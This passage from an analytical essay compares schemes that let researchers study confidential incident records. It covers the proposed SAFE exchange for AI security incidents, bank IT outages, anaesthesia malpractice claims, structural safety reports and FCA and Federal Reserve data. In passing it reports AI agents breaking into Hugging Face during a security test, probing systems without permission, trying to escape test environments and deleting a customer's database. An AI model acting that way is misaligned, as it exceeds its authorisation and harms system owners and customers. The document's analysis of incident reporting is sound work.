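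In the remaining design, researchers see the records themselves, in a setting the intermediary controls. Statistical offices do this through secure laboratories and remote desktops, where approved researchers write their own analyses and staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers can then follow up unexpected findings. Someone studying deletions might notice that many happened after a long session and test whether session length matters more than confirmation, which a coder's four-item form would not have allowed. However, the developer has to accept that outsiders will read individual records, and many objections to access are about this.

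### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed current proposal for AI comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and recommend improvements.

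Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The duty would apply even if the agent took a real system for a simulation, so members could not use that mistake as a reason not to report a test that went wrong. Members would preserve the prompts, the agent's traces and tool calls, and its identities, permissions and credentials, which are many of the details missing from public collections of agent failures.

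Under the draft, a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. SAFE would go beyond aggregation-only terms because members would publish accounts of their own incidents. But the duty to publish within 30 days is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and a company facing a lawsuit could probably invoke one of them.

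Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's reporting system, ASRS. He compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can observe all its actions, to a flight recorder. This comparison combines two aviation systems. ASRS collects written accounts from people, while ASIAS receives recorder data from routine flights. SAFE would collect data similar to a flight recorder's, but the evidence Axios lists comes from incidents. SAFE could use that evidence to describe how agents fail, but it would also need data from uneventful runs to calculate how often they fail.

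Some companies could supply the missing counts. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* mentions that Uber has a system that reconstructs what its AI agents did, from prompt to outcome, and handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. If SAFE asked each member for its number of sessions, much as ORX asks banks for their income, it could start to calculate rates.

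### Objections to SAFE

Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but objects to who would run it. ASRS depends on a custodian that is public, has no enforcement powers and sells nothing to the industry. SAFE would be made up of participating organisations, with governments admitted only as "non-controlling observers". He expects the founders' concerns to shape what counts as an incident and how analysts classify it, and argues that such choices are hard to undo. His example is the private coordination of internet names and addresses, which began in 1998 and took almost twenty years to gain broad international legitimacy.

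The Linux Foundation's answer is neutral governance, under which no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. Nvidia has also given up formal responsibility for the alliance, which moved to the foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack. These changes protect against control by one company better than against control by companies in general. Pilots mainly feared the FAA, so putting NASA in charge removed the main threat. An AI developer also has to worry about competitors, customers and lawyers, and some of SAFE's members are competitors or customers of the companies that would report to it. Preventing government control doesn't address those concerns. SAFE would need a staff separate from its members, and rules that stop members from reading one another's raw reports.

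Accascina also wants lessons to be public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited. A company could correct errors and point out dangers in publishing, but could not decide alone that publication was unsafe. That would settle one dispute the Five Safes leaves open, although someone independent would still have to make the ruling.

A more serious difficulty is that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details, Axios reports. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Willingness during a consultation is weak evidence, because no company has yet had to file a report that could lose it a court case. An FAA-style waiver would not solve the problem, because it covers only the regulator's own penalties, such as fines for pilots. It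 would not stop a customer from suing after an agent deleted their database. Protection from such lawsuits would probably require legislation.

In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. He pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. He asked what leverage SAFE would have. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a company would record an embarrassing event.

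Flores's contrast with aviation is slightly too strong. By his own account, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed it, so victims can sometimes detect incidents without the developer's help. But they see only attacks that reach them. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, only the company running the test can see it, which makes such near misses the easiest incidents to withhold. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, considers reports of them the most valuable because they otherwise never become public.

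SAFE's membership limits what it could learn. The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft and Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. SAFE might hear about an attack by an OpenAI agent from Hugging Face, which is a member, but Hugging Face would not have the agent's full transcript. When asked in Prague whether members would share with rivals, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, conceded that companies would weigh their own interests. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), he pointed to the number of participants and to a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" awaiting vetting. More members would add more companies that use agents, but for learning about the most capable models, the absence of those four developers matters more than how many companies are waiting to join.

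### Sharing among the leading developers

Those four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, as do Amazon and Microsoft, which are in both groups. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Its membership fits the problem of dangerous models better than SAFE's does. But members share this information with each other, and outsiders get only the general papers the Forum publishes. With so few companies, even a total would often fail the tests for safe publication.

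Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to have running by early 2027, according to a Hindi-language article by ETV Bharat (2026) that relays reporting by *The Information*. It would mainly set practical criteria for the companies' public safety commitments, and they have not decided whether it should also evaluate models. If it did, it might one day hold evaluation records, but nothing in the article suggests that researchers could use them.

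The table compares these arrangements by who pays, who decides and who benefits.

| Arrangement | Who funds it | Who governs it | Who can query the records | What outside researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | FAA | NASA runs it | Anyone, once NASA has de-identified them | Individual reports and bulletins |
| ASIAS | Mainly the FAA | Government and industry board | MITRE's analysts; airlines can see pooled benchmarks | Occasional published findings |
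| PARTS | Mainly NHTSA | NHTSA and carmakers | MITRE's analysts | Published pooled results |
| ORX | Member banks | Member banks | Members, for anonymised losses | Summaries and occasional joint studies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Members share directly | General papers |
| SAFE (draft) | Not announced | Independent governance promised | Not settled | Recommendations and possibly reusable tests |

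SAFE's funding could determine much about how it operates. The Linux Foundation runs some of its other projects as directed funds. Under its agreement for the Confidential Computing Consortium, for example, a governing board oversees money raised for the project, and only foundation members may join. If SAFE adopted that model, the companies that file reports would also pay the analysts who judge them. In aviation and road safety, public agencies pay, which makes it easier to justify publishing results that embarrass the industry.

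Outside researchers can take part in SAFE, mostly as contributors. The draft invites independent researchers to join, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says the alliance is open to them. The planned outputs include tests, detection rules and reference configurations that anyone could inspect. A researcher could run one of these tests on a new agent, but the test would not show whether SAFE's analysts had interpreted the original incidents correctly.

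Academics have proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' responses to them, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Ruth Appel, one of the academics, points out that a flaw in one system often exists in others, so reporting it to a single developer leaves the other systems exposed. The proposal also calls for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. The center would let researchers see flaws that they and others had found, but it would not give them access to developers' private incident files.

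## Professional bodies as intermediaries

A professional body might obtain private incident files more easily, because the developers' own engineers may already belong to it. Its members also have knowledge that a general research office would lack. For example, someone who has run a large database can often tell whether an agent's mistake or a careless permission setting caused a deletion, and knows which logs to ask for if the file doesn't show the cause.

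Members of a professional body work for competing firms, so between them they know what records the industry keeps and who could release them. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing (formerly the British Computer Society), has an IT Leaders Forum with over 4,000 members, according to *IT Failures in Nine Banks* by Ringland and Steinmueller (2025). BCS has no power to fine a company that admits a failure. *Operational resilience*, from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), argues that an independent body is likely to be better at overcoming firms' reluctance to admit mistakes. It gives the example of British healthcare, where independent investigators do not apportion blame.

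Ethical codes give record holders limited assurance. BCS can discipline a member who leaks a file, but an expelled member can carry on working because, as BCS's *Digitalisation* (2022) points out, British software engineers do not need a licence. The code can also keep records inside companies. It calls for regard for the public interest, but it forbids members to disclose confidential information without permission from their employer or client, unless legislation requires it. An engineer who knows of an incident would therefore normally need the company's permission to give the logs to a BCS researcher, and BCS cannot compel the company to grant it.

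Letting developers choose whether to supply records can also distort the results. Suppose developer A, which had 40 of the 60 incidents in the earlier example, withdrew after a bad quarter. The published total would fall by two-thirds even if every agent behaved as before.

Members' loyalty to their employers is also a problem when they review records. Because there are so few leading AI developers, many of the people best able to review one developer's files work for a competitor, used to work for the developer under review, or hope to work for one of the two. Retired engineers and academics have fewer conflicts but may not know the current products. Professional bodies would also need more funding. The members of the BCS working group behind the 2022 report were unpaid, and volunteers are enough for meetings and reports. But a body holding agent logs that contain customers' emails and working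 passwords would have to pay for secure storage and for staff to respond to a break-in.

### BCS and the missing data on software failures

The working group set out to measure the harm that software failures do to the British economy. It looked for a national archive of major failures and their costs but found none. BCS explained that no government department could easily compile one, because nearly every organisation now depends on software and no department oversees them all. For case studies, the group relied heavily on the trade publication *Computer Weekly*.

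To estimate the national cost, the working group had to adapt figures from elsewhere. A 2002 study for the US standards institute NIST estimated that software errors cost the American economy $59 billion, or $97 billion in 2022 prices. Tricentis, a company that sells software testing, counted failures reported in the English-language press in 2017 and arrived at a total of $1.7 trillion. The working group found that this total included the entire $400 billion cost of the F-35 fighter programme, to which software problems had reportedly added $1.7 billion.

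Only 80 of the 314 companies in the Tricentis count had a figure for losses or affected assets. The group estimated that those 80 had actual losses of around $20 billion and extrapolated to $51 billion for all the companies, although applying the average loss of the 80 to all 314 would give nearly $80 billion. It then scaled the American and Tricentis figures to the size of the British economy and settled on £12 billion a year. The group had enough expertise to expose a large error in someone else's estimate, but could not make up for the missing records.

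The group considered recommending a hub where organisations could share case studies of failures, perhaps within a research centre. It decided that the obstacles were too great for a stand-alone initiative and that demand for a hub might emerge from its other proposals. It noted that companies often do not want to share information about their failures, and that in business software neither the supplier nor the customer may see any advantage in making a failure visible. The group suggested first studying how industries such as chemicals and aerospace share accident reports.

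The group also left out the risks specific to AI systems, which it considered well covered elsewhere. Its experience is still relevant to how hard it is to obtain records, because AI software has the same general weaknesses as other software. But the group had no findings on how AI systems fail.

BCS's *Service resilience and software risk* (2023) then urged the government to measure the performance of its own services and share the results. In September 2024, BCS's *Transparency* concluded that "Market forces cannot provide this data", because a company that reveals its failures risks its reputation and may help its rivals. It recommended a central point for collecting incident reports, similar to the mandatory system that the Civil Aviation Authority has run since 1976.

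### What the nine banks' outages showed

Parliament's Treasury Committee, not BCS, obtained the detailed records that appeared in 2025. Nine major banks and building societies had given the committee data on more than 150 outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted a total of 803 hours. Committees of MPs can formally demand papers, and a bank that refused would have attracted bad publicity. In April, BCS brought IT professionals together to discuss the data.

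Ringland and Steinmueller report that mobile, online and payment services accounted for 70% of the outages and 80% of the hours. About half of the outages followed attempts to change or update software. Third-party software or systems caused 17%, and the banks described fewer than ten outages as possibly related to cyber-attacks. The participants concluded that banks could reduce disruption by testing changes better, grouping upgrades together and announcing planned downtime. A single bank with only a dozen or so outages of its own could not have been confident that software changes were such a common cause across the industry.

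The figure of 803 hours of downtime is harder to interpret. Ringland and Steinmueller calculated that a single system with that much downtime in two years would have been available about 95.6% of the time (it is closer to 95.4%). But the 803 hours were spread across nine banks, an average of 89 hours each, or 99.5% availability, and each bank runs many services. Ringland and Steinmueller put average availability per service at over 99%.

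The length of an outage is also a poor measure of harm. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused an outage of only a few hours for many organisations, but Microsoft estimated that it directly affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Ringland and Steinmueller therefore recommend counting the people affected as well as the time lost, and they discuss "lost user hours" as a measure. That measure still gives an hour's delay in buying a house the same weight as an hour's delay in checking a bank balance.

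It was also unclear what the banks counted as third-party software, because they build open-source components into applications that they regard as their own. BCS's papers differ on the share of outages attributed to changes. Ringland and Steinmueller give about half, while *Availability* (June 2025) gives 43%, a difference of about ten outages out of 150. Another researcher could recount the outages because the Treasury Committee's data were public, but could not have done so if an intermediary had released only the percentage.

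### Whether BCS asked for confidential records

The April meeting produced two proposals for obtaining more data. BCS would approach the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a joint initiative of the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance, about sharing data in financial services. It would also approach the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about sharing across other essential industries. Both were sensible choices because CMORG already brings the central bank and the banks together, and the NCSC runs a confidential platform where security professionals share information about threats.

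Ringland and Steinmueller expected competition, confidentiality and blame to be obstacles. They suggest that staff investigate their own software's failures less readily than attacks by outsiders because the people responsible for the software try to avoid blame. However, public websites such as Downdetector already show when a bank's service is down. Since the bank can no longer keep the outage secret, it may have less to lose by sharing the cause, especially if other banks do the same.

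The June paper on sharing the causes and effects of IT failures deals mainly with vocabulary and does not request confidential records. BCS recommends existing terms for software vulnerabilities and for the effects on users. It finds no common terms for causes, so it offers nine draft categories, which it acknowledges need more work. Some of the categories overlap, so two banks could classify the same outage differently. If an engineer mistypes a setting, for example, one bank could record a "human error" and the other a "configuration error". Researchers would need to agree on how to classify causes before pooling any records, but that agreement would not give them access to the records.

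In July, BCS's *Treat IT resilience like we treat safety* (2025) again appealed to the government, asking for visibility of all digital incidents above a threshold in essential industries, whatever their cause, and for official support for sharing root causes, perhaps on the NCSC's platform. It described IT as the exception, since most industries accept the case for sharing information about failures.

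BCS's August summary, *Availability/Service Resilience* (2025), lists the recommendations that still needed action, but the list does not include CMORG, the NCSC or access to confidential records. The omission is ambiguous because the summary says many earlier recommendations had been implemented but does not name them. BCS might also have contacted both organisations privately. The working group's plans for 2026, set out in *Availability and Service Resilience* (Ringland, Steinmueller and colleagues, 2025), cover AI tools, awareness, standards and education, and end with a call for volunteers. By March 2026 attention had moved to company boards. In *What could move the dial?*, Milton, Steinmueller and Ringland (2026) called the regulatory regime "questionably effective" and advised IT staff to stress how failures damage an organisation's reputation.

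In its list of the forum's papers, which runs to April 2026, BCS describes none of them as reporting a request to a regulator or company for confidential records on pooled terms, or a reply to one. The forum's well-connected volunteers have spent four years on the problem without publicly reaching the stage of asking for such records. Because there is no known reply, the BCS case cannot show that banks or regulators would refuse.

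A request for totals might have had some success. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) released pooled incident counts under freedom of information law (FCA, *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents*, 2026). However, the FCA does not log whether an incident involved an AI service, and the law limits its disclosure of the confidential information it receives.

### How anaesthetists read the insurers' files

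The American Society of Anesthesiologists got access to confidential files from insurers. In the mid-1980s, anaesthetists were paying some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine. The society's Closed Claims Project asked insurers to let practising anaesthetists read the files of closed malpractice claims. A typical file held the medical and anaesthetic records, statements from the staff involved, experts' opinions and the amount paid. Reviewers filled in a form for each claim at the insurer's office and added a short summary.

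One early discovery came in 1988, when Robert Caplan and colleagues described 14 cases of sudden cardiac arrest in healthy patients under spinal anaesthesia among the first 900 or so claims. A single hospital might have seen one such case in many years and taken it for bad luck. By comparing the cases, the reviewers could look for shared warning signs and problems with treatment.

In 1990, Caplan and colleagues reported that breathing problems were the largest source of injury, accounting for 522 of 1,541 claims (34%), and that 85% of these claims involved death or brain damage. Almost three-quarters of them came from three causes: inadequate ventilation (196), a breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe (94), and difficulty inserting the tube (87). The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most injuries of the first two kinds. That finding supported the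 use of devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath, and the society later issued guidelines on difficult airways.

It is harder to say how many lives this saved. The society had already adopted monitoring standards in 1986, before the 1990 study. Frederick Cheney and colleagues found in 2006 that the proportion of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000, but that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitoring devices. The project also has no figures for how many anaesthetics patients received or how many injured patients never sued.

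Reviewers can disagree even when they have full files. In 1996, Karen Posner and colleagues found that pairs of anaesthetists who independently judged the quality of care in the same claims agreed on 62% of them. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.37, not much higher than the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers reached on the severity of AI incidents.

Knowing the outcome also affects judgement. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists case descriptions that differed only in the severity of the injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Someone reviewing a deletion by an AI agent would probably judge the agent more harshly after reading that the customer went bankrupt. An intermediary could reduce this bias by having one reviewer record the loss and another assess the cause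 without knowing the loss.

### Structural engineers and confidential reports

In Britain, a scheme called CROSS collects accounts of structural safety problems written by the people who noticed them. It began in 2005 as Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety, with support from the Institution of Structural Engineers, the Institution of Civil Engineers and the Health and Safety Executive. It adapted confidential reporting from aviation. An engineer who finds a cracked beam or a dangerous design error can report it without making public whose building it is. Staff remove identifying details, a panel of experts adds comments, and CROSS publishes the result.

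Readers therefore get de-identified records, as they do from NASA's aviation scheme, but with expert commentary added. Britain has enough buildings that a description of a cracked beam rarely identifies the building. As in aviation, researchers cannot calculate failure rates from voluntary reports.

A warning about lightweight concrete shows both the value of the scheme and its limits. Part of the roof of an English primary school collapsed in 2018. In May 2019, the committee of engineers that worked alongside CROSS issued a public alert about reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), the material in the roof. The committee warned that planks installed before 1980 were past their expected service life and recommended that owners consider replacing them, but it couldn't make anyone inspect a roof. At the end of August 2023, after further failures, the government told more than 100 schools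 and other education settings in England to close areas built with RAAC.

Parliament later made some reporting compulsory through the Building Safety Act 2022, which requires those responsible for higher-risk buildings in England to report certain serious structural and fire safety problems to the regulator. CROSS, which had expanded to cover fire safety, still takes voluntary reports and can collect smaller problems and early doubts that the law does not require anyone to report.

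### AI in radiology and hospital care

The American College of Radiology has already built a registry for AI, called Assess-AI. Hospitals and imaging centres that join send it the results of AI products that look for signs of disease in scans, along with details such as the type of scanner and the patient's age and sex. The registry compares each result with the radiologist's report. Members can follow a product's performance over time and compare their figures with those of other sites.

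The registry collects routine scans as well as failures, so it has the total number of scans needed to calculate a failure rate, which public AI incident collections lack. Its records come from the hospitals that use the products rather than the companies that sell them. A hospital has good reason to find out if a product has become less accurate since a new scanner arrived, whereas the seller might prefer not to publicise the drop in accuracy.

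Agreement with the radiologist is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If the AI product and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the registry counts them as agreeing. A radiologist who sees the AI result before writing the report may also repeat its mistake. Later biopsies or follow-up scans would be a better test, but hospitals would have to link them to the original scan. The registry's main readers are its members, so an outside researcher would still need the college's cooperation for any analysis it had not published.

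Harmful events need a different reporting channel. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommended that hospitals voluntarily report AI-related safety events to an independent organisation, with identities hidden. Neither is a professional body in the strict sense. Because the Joint Commission controls accreditation, hospitals could fear it as pilots feared the aviation regulator.

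Patient safety organisations offer a way round this. The US government lists them to receive confidential reports from healthcare providers. Under a 2005 federal law, the analysis that a hospital prepares for these organisations is generally privileged, so a patient's lawyer usually can't obtain it or use it in court. The patient's medical record does not become secret, and the patient can still sue. The law protects the hospital's candid account of what went wrong, which is the part of an incident record that an AI company's lawyers would be most reluctant to release.

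Blinding reports limits their use in research. If two hospitals report the same failure of the same product, analysts need to know the product and version to recognise the pattern, so a useful report would hide the hospital but not the software. The guidance on where to send reports is also voluntary, so hospitals may not send any.

### What made access possible

The table compares how these bodies approached the people who held the records.

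| Scheme | Who supplies the records | Why they take part | What makes sharing safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Claims Project | Malpractice insurers | Fewer injuries mean fewer payouts | Claims have ended and files stay with the insurer |
| CROSS | Individual engineers | To warn others and get expert comment | Staff remove names and locations |
| Assess-AI | Hospitals and imaging centres | To check products and compare results with other sites | Comparisons use pooled figures |
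| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals | To learn from other hospitals' failures | Blinded reports, with legal privilege through patient safety organisations |
| BCS proposals | Banks and operators of essential services | Possible shared learning about suppliers | No agreed protection |

The anaesthetists' decision to use insurers' records probably mattered most. Hospitals had reason to fear a study of their mistakes, but insurers paid for those mistakes and wanted fewer of them. A single insurer also held files on many hospitals in a broadly similar form. BCS had no equivalent record holder to approach. Software contracts usually protect the supplier, as BCS observed in 2022, and there is little record of customers claiming successfully after an outage. Insurers therefore build up few liability files. A closed-claims study of AI agents would face the same shortage unless customers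 could recover their losses from developers or insure against them.

The anaesthetists reduced legal risk by waiting until each claim had ended before reviewing it. This made the information older, but a reviewer's opinion could no longer affect the case. American hospitals can instead rely on a statutory privilege. A professional body that offers AI developers only a promise of confidentiality gives them much less legal protection.

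The anaesthetists also benefited from asking a narrow question. They brought insurers a form that showed exactly what the reviewers would record. BCS's requests covered the causes and effects of digital failures across many industries, and the categories were still unsettled. A first request about AI agents might cover only deletions and use a short form that a company's lawyer could assess in an afternoon.

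The radiologists' approach also avoids the problem of having so few AI developers. Thousands of companies use agents and many keep their own logs, so a body such as BCS could seek records from its members' employers instead of from the five developers. If hundreds of companies contributed and no small group of them dominated the total, it could publish rates by type of task about as safely as in the 300-hospital example. However, those logs would not cover failures during the developers' own tests.

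## Confidential incident reports held by regulators

Developers must now report some of those failures to a government office. California has required developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents since January 2026, and New York and the European Union have passed similar laws. Regulators can demand records that a professional body can only request. But the law usually forbids them to pass on a company's report, so researchers can learn from it only if the regulator publishes pooled findings, answers a freedom-of-information request, or lets them work with the records under an agreement.

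British financial firms have reported failures to their regulator, the FCA, for years, so their experience gives some idea of what to expect from the newer AI laws.

### How a filed report becomes confidential

Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* makes information confidential if the FCA received it in the course of its work and it concerns the affairs of any person, including a company. To disclose it, the FCA needs consent from the firm that supplied it and from anyone else it concerns. If a bank's AI agent sent payments to the wrong accounts and the bank's report described a flaw in the supplier's model, a researcher would probably need consent from both the bank and the supplier to see the report.

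Information that firms volunteer gets the same protection as information they have to provide. The restriction also applies to anyone who obtains the information from the FCA, directly or indirectly, and breaking it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

Section 348 makes an exception for a summary or collection of information from which nobody can work out anything about a particular person, which in effect puts aggregation-only terms into the statute. But it sets no minimum count or p% rule. In the earlier example of five developers with 60 incidents, developer B could subtract its own figure and learn that A had at most 48. It is unclear whether a court would regard that upper limit as information about A, and officials who face prosecution for a mistake have good reason to be cautious.

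Section 348 also applies directly to people whom the FCA engages to provide services and to experts it instructs. So the FCA could apparently hire a university or a professional body to read the full reports and publish a pooled summary without a change in the law. The researchers would face the same criminal liability as FCA staff. However, the FCA does not have to commission such work, and researchers have no right to demand it.

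Despite the restriction, anyone can ask the banks directly, as MPs did to get the nine banks' outage data, but researchers cannot compel a bank to answer.

### What the FCA published from its own files

The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) shows what a regulator can learn by pooling firms' incident reports. Firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA in 2019, and 17% of them resulted from changes to technology. This figure alone could not show how risky a change was, because the reports left out changes that went well.

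The FCA therefore asked a sample of firms for data on all the changes they had made to their live systems that year. The firms reported more than a million changes, an average of 35,000 each, which implies a sample of around 30 firms. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. They classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, and these caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%.

The sample included more than 13,767 incidents caused by changes, about 80 times as many as the whole industry had reported to the FCA. Most were too minor to report, and only 14% affected customers. A researcher who had read every report to the FCA would still have missed nearly all of these incidents and lacked the denominator needed to calculate a rate. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it collected reports only of serious incidents.

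Many firms send major changes to a committee for approval. In the same data, these committees approved more than 90% of the changes, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how well they worked as a safeguard. Users who have to approve an AI agent's actions may be no more selective, and a regulator could check this by collecting records of approvals and refusals as well as failures.

Some of the FCA's other conclusions are harder to assess. Firms that made small, frequent releases had fewer failures, but so did firms with less legacy technology. Newer systems might make frequent releases easier and failures rarer. With around 30 firms, it would be difficult to separate the effect of frequent releases from that of newer systems even with the underlying records, and outsiders have only the pooled results.

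The share of incidents that resulted from changes also depends on which incidents the analyst counts, and a regulator that publishes only one percentage makes that choice for its readers. The FCA gives 17% for reported incidents, 7.4% for those that affected customers and 24% for those that firms rated as highly severe. For the nine banks' outages, the share was about half.

### What freedom-of-information requests can obtain

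Anyone can ask a British public authority for information it holds, but the Freedom of Information Act gives the authority an absolute exemption if another law forbids disclosure. The FCA relies on this exemption for material covered by section 348. Because the exemption is absolute, a requester cannot argue that the public interest in a record outweighs its confidentiality.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which hears complaints about refusals, has upheld this approach. In *Financial Conduct Authority (Other)* (2019), the ICO agreed that the FCA could withhold a 2010 review of the broker ICAP, although the review was nine years old by then. Requesters have had more success in learning whether records exist. In *Financial Conduct Authority (Other) IC-50103* (2021), the ICO ruled that the FCA was wrong to refuse to confirm or deny whether it held certain correspondence with a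 company.

Requests for totals avoid the confidentiality problem, but the answers depend on how officials have categorised the reports. In the July 2026 release mentioned earlier, the FCA said that firms had reported 5,313 operational incidents since 2021. Third parties caused 1,421 of these, including 391 from cyber-attacks and 64 involving cloud providers. The requester also asked how many of the cloud incidents involved AI services, giving Anthropic and ChatGPT as examples. The FCA replied that it did not record this. Finding out would require staff to read the reports and perhaps contact the firms, which it said would amount to creating new information.

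The FCA had been more helpful with a similar question four years earlier. It said that 113 reports in 2022 concerned third-party failures and that it did not routinely classify the third parties, but staff reviewed the data by hand and identified 21 technology suppliers (FCA, 2022). The AI question concerned only 64 incidents, so the number of files alone doesn't explain the refusal. Perhaps the reports did not name the AI service. A label for AI involvement on the reporting form would have avoided the problem without revealing anything about any firm.

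In *The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the ICO also accepted that the FCA probably held no information on a specific type of breach that a complainant had asked about.

Totals released to different requesters are easy to misread when compared. FStech's *FCA sees huge rise in cyber incident reports* says that cyber incidents rose from 69 in 2017 to 819 in 2018, according to figures obtained by the accountancy firm RSM. But the journalist Rachel Wolcott reports that the FCA counted 849 operational and cyber incidents together in its 2018/19 financial year, so the 819 probably included ordinary IT failures. Insurance Age's *FOI* puts cyber reports at 63 in 2025/26. Much of the apparent fall of more than 90% from 819 to 63 may come from a change in what was counted.

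The number of reports can also exceed the number of incidents, because a failure at one supplier can affect several firms. The 401 reports that the FCA had received by mid-November 2022 concerned only 335 separate incidents. The FCA warns in *Information on cyber security* (2025) that its figures may change as investigations into causes continue.

### The reporting rules that start in 2027

The FCA's new rules will make the reports more consistent. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out a regime shared with the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority. The regime starts on 18 March 2027. About 90% of FCA-regulated firms will fill in a short form with ten required questions. Banks, insurers and certain other firms will give more detail and update their reports as an incident develops, normally sending the last update within 30 working days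 of resolving it.

The FCA requires a firm to report an incident if the firm reasonably believes the incident could cause consumers intolerable harm or threaten a firm's soundness, market stability, or confidence in the market. Some respondents to the consultation asked for numerical thresholds, but the FCA refused because firms vary so much in size. Two firms may therefore still reach different decisions about similar incidents.

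The new system does not cover near misses. FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), the accompanying guidance, gives the example of a failed attempt to overwhelm a firm's website with traffic. Firms may still need to tell their supervisors about a near miss through the usual channels, but not on the standard form. If a spending limit stopped an AI agent from making thousands of wrong payments, the event would therefore be missing from the data that are easiest to pool.

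The short form classifies incidents as disruption or data loss, neither of which shows whether an AI system failed. Under a separate part of the rules, larger firms will file a register of the suppliers they depend on most. The FCA could use it to look for AI failures by finding the firms that use a particular AI company and reading their incident reports. The FCA plans to share findings from the new data with the industry in the medium to long term. It describes the findings mainly as a way to improve firms' practices and guide its own work, so researchers may see only the general lessons.

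### Research on confidential data at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve economists have gone much further with confidential records. Large US banks send the Federal Reserve detailed data for its annual stress tests, which estimate whether the banks could survive a severe recession. The data include individual operational losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar causes. Federal regulations (eCFR) exempt confidential supervisory information, including anything derived from it, from freedom-of-information requests.

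*Using Confidential Supervisory Data for Supervisory Monitoring, Internal Analysis and External Research*, a paper Nichols wrote at the Federal Reserve around 2015, describes the conditions for research. Staff had to get approval for a project before using the data. They could publish in academic journals under their own names, on the understanding that the views were not the Federal Reserve's. Their results had to be aggregated enough that a reader could not identify a bank or a borrower, even indirectly. "External research" meant research published outside the Federal Reserve, and only its staff had access to the data.

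Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, used these data to study 299,673 losses at 38 banks between 2001 and 2016. Two earlier studies using commercial databases had about 2,400 and 7,300 losses. The three economists, all at regional Federal Reserve banks, found that a bank with 1% more assets had operational losses about 1.2% higher, so large banks lost more for each dollar of assets. They could also study the most extreme 0.1% of losses relative to a bank's size, about 300 events. This would have been very hard to do reliably with a few thousand losses taken from press reports, which miss many events.

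Even this dataset provides little information about computer failures. Business disruption and system failures accounted for only 0.5% of the money lost, or $1.3 billion, while almost 80% came from faulty products, improper business practices and failures of duty to clients. But the banks recorded their own losses, and a bank may lose little when its app stops working for a day, even if its customers miss rent payments. An AI regulator that measured incidents by their cost to the developer could similarly miss most of the harm.

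Researchers also depend on the regulator continuing to collect the data. In 2018, Congress raised the size threshold to reduce the burden on smaller banks. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets no longer have to file, so future studies will not include them.

*Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* is listed as Curti, Mihov and Frame (2018) but was revised in 2021. By the time of the revised version, one author had moved to the University of Kansas and another to the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. All three had worked for the Federal Reserve when they wrote the earlier version, so the paper doesn't show that outsiders can get access to the confidential records. For most academics, the practical route would be to find a co-author on the staff and a question that the institution wants answered. The Federal Reserve also publishes totals,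 and its *Operational Risk Model* puts operational losses since 2000 at nearly $450 billion for the banks in its stress tests.

### What AI developers must report

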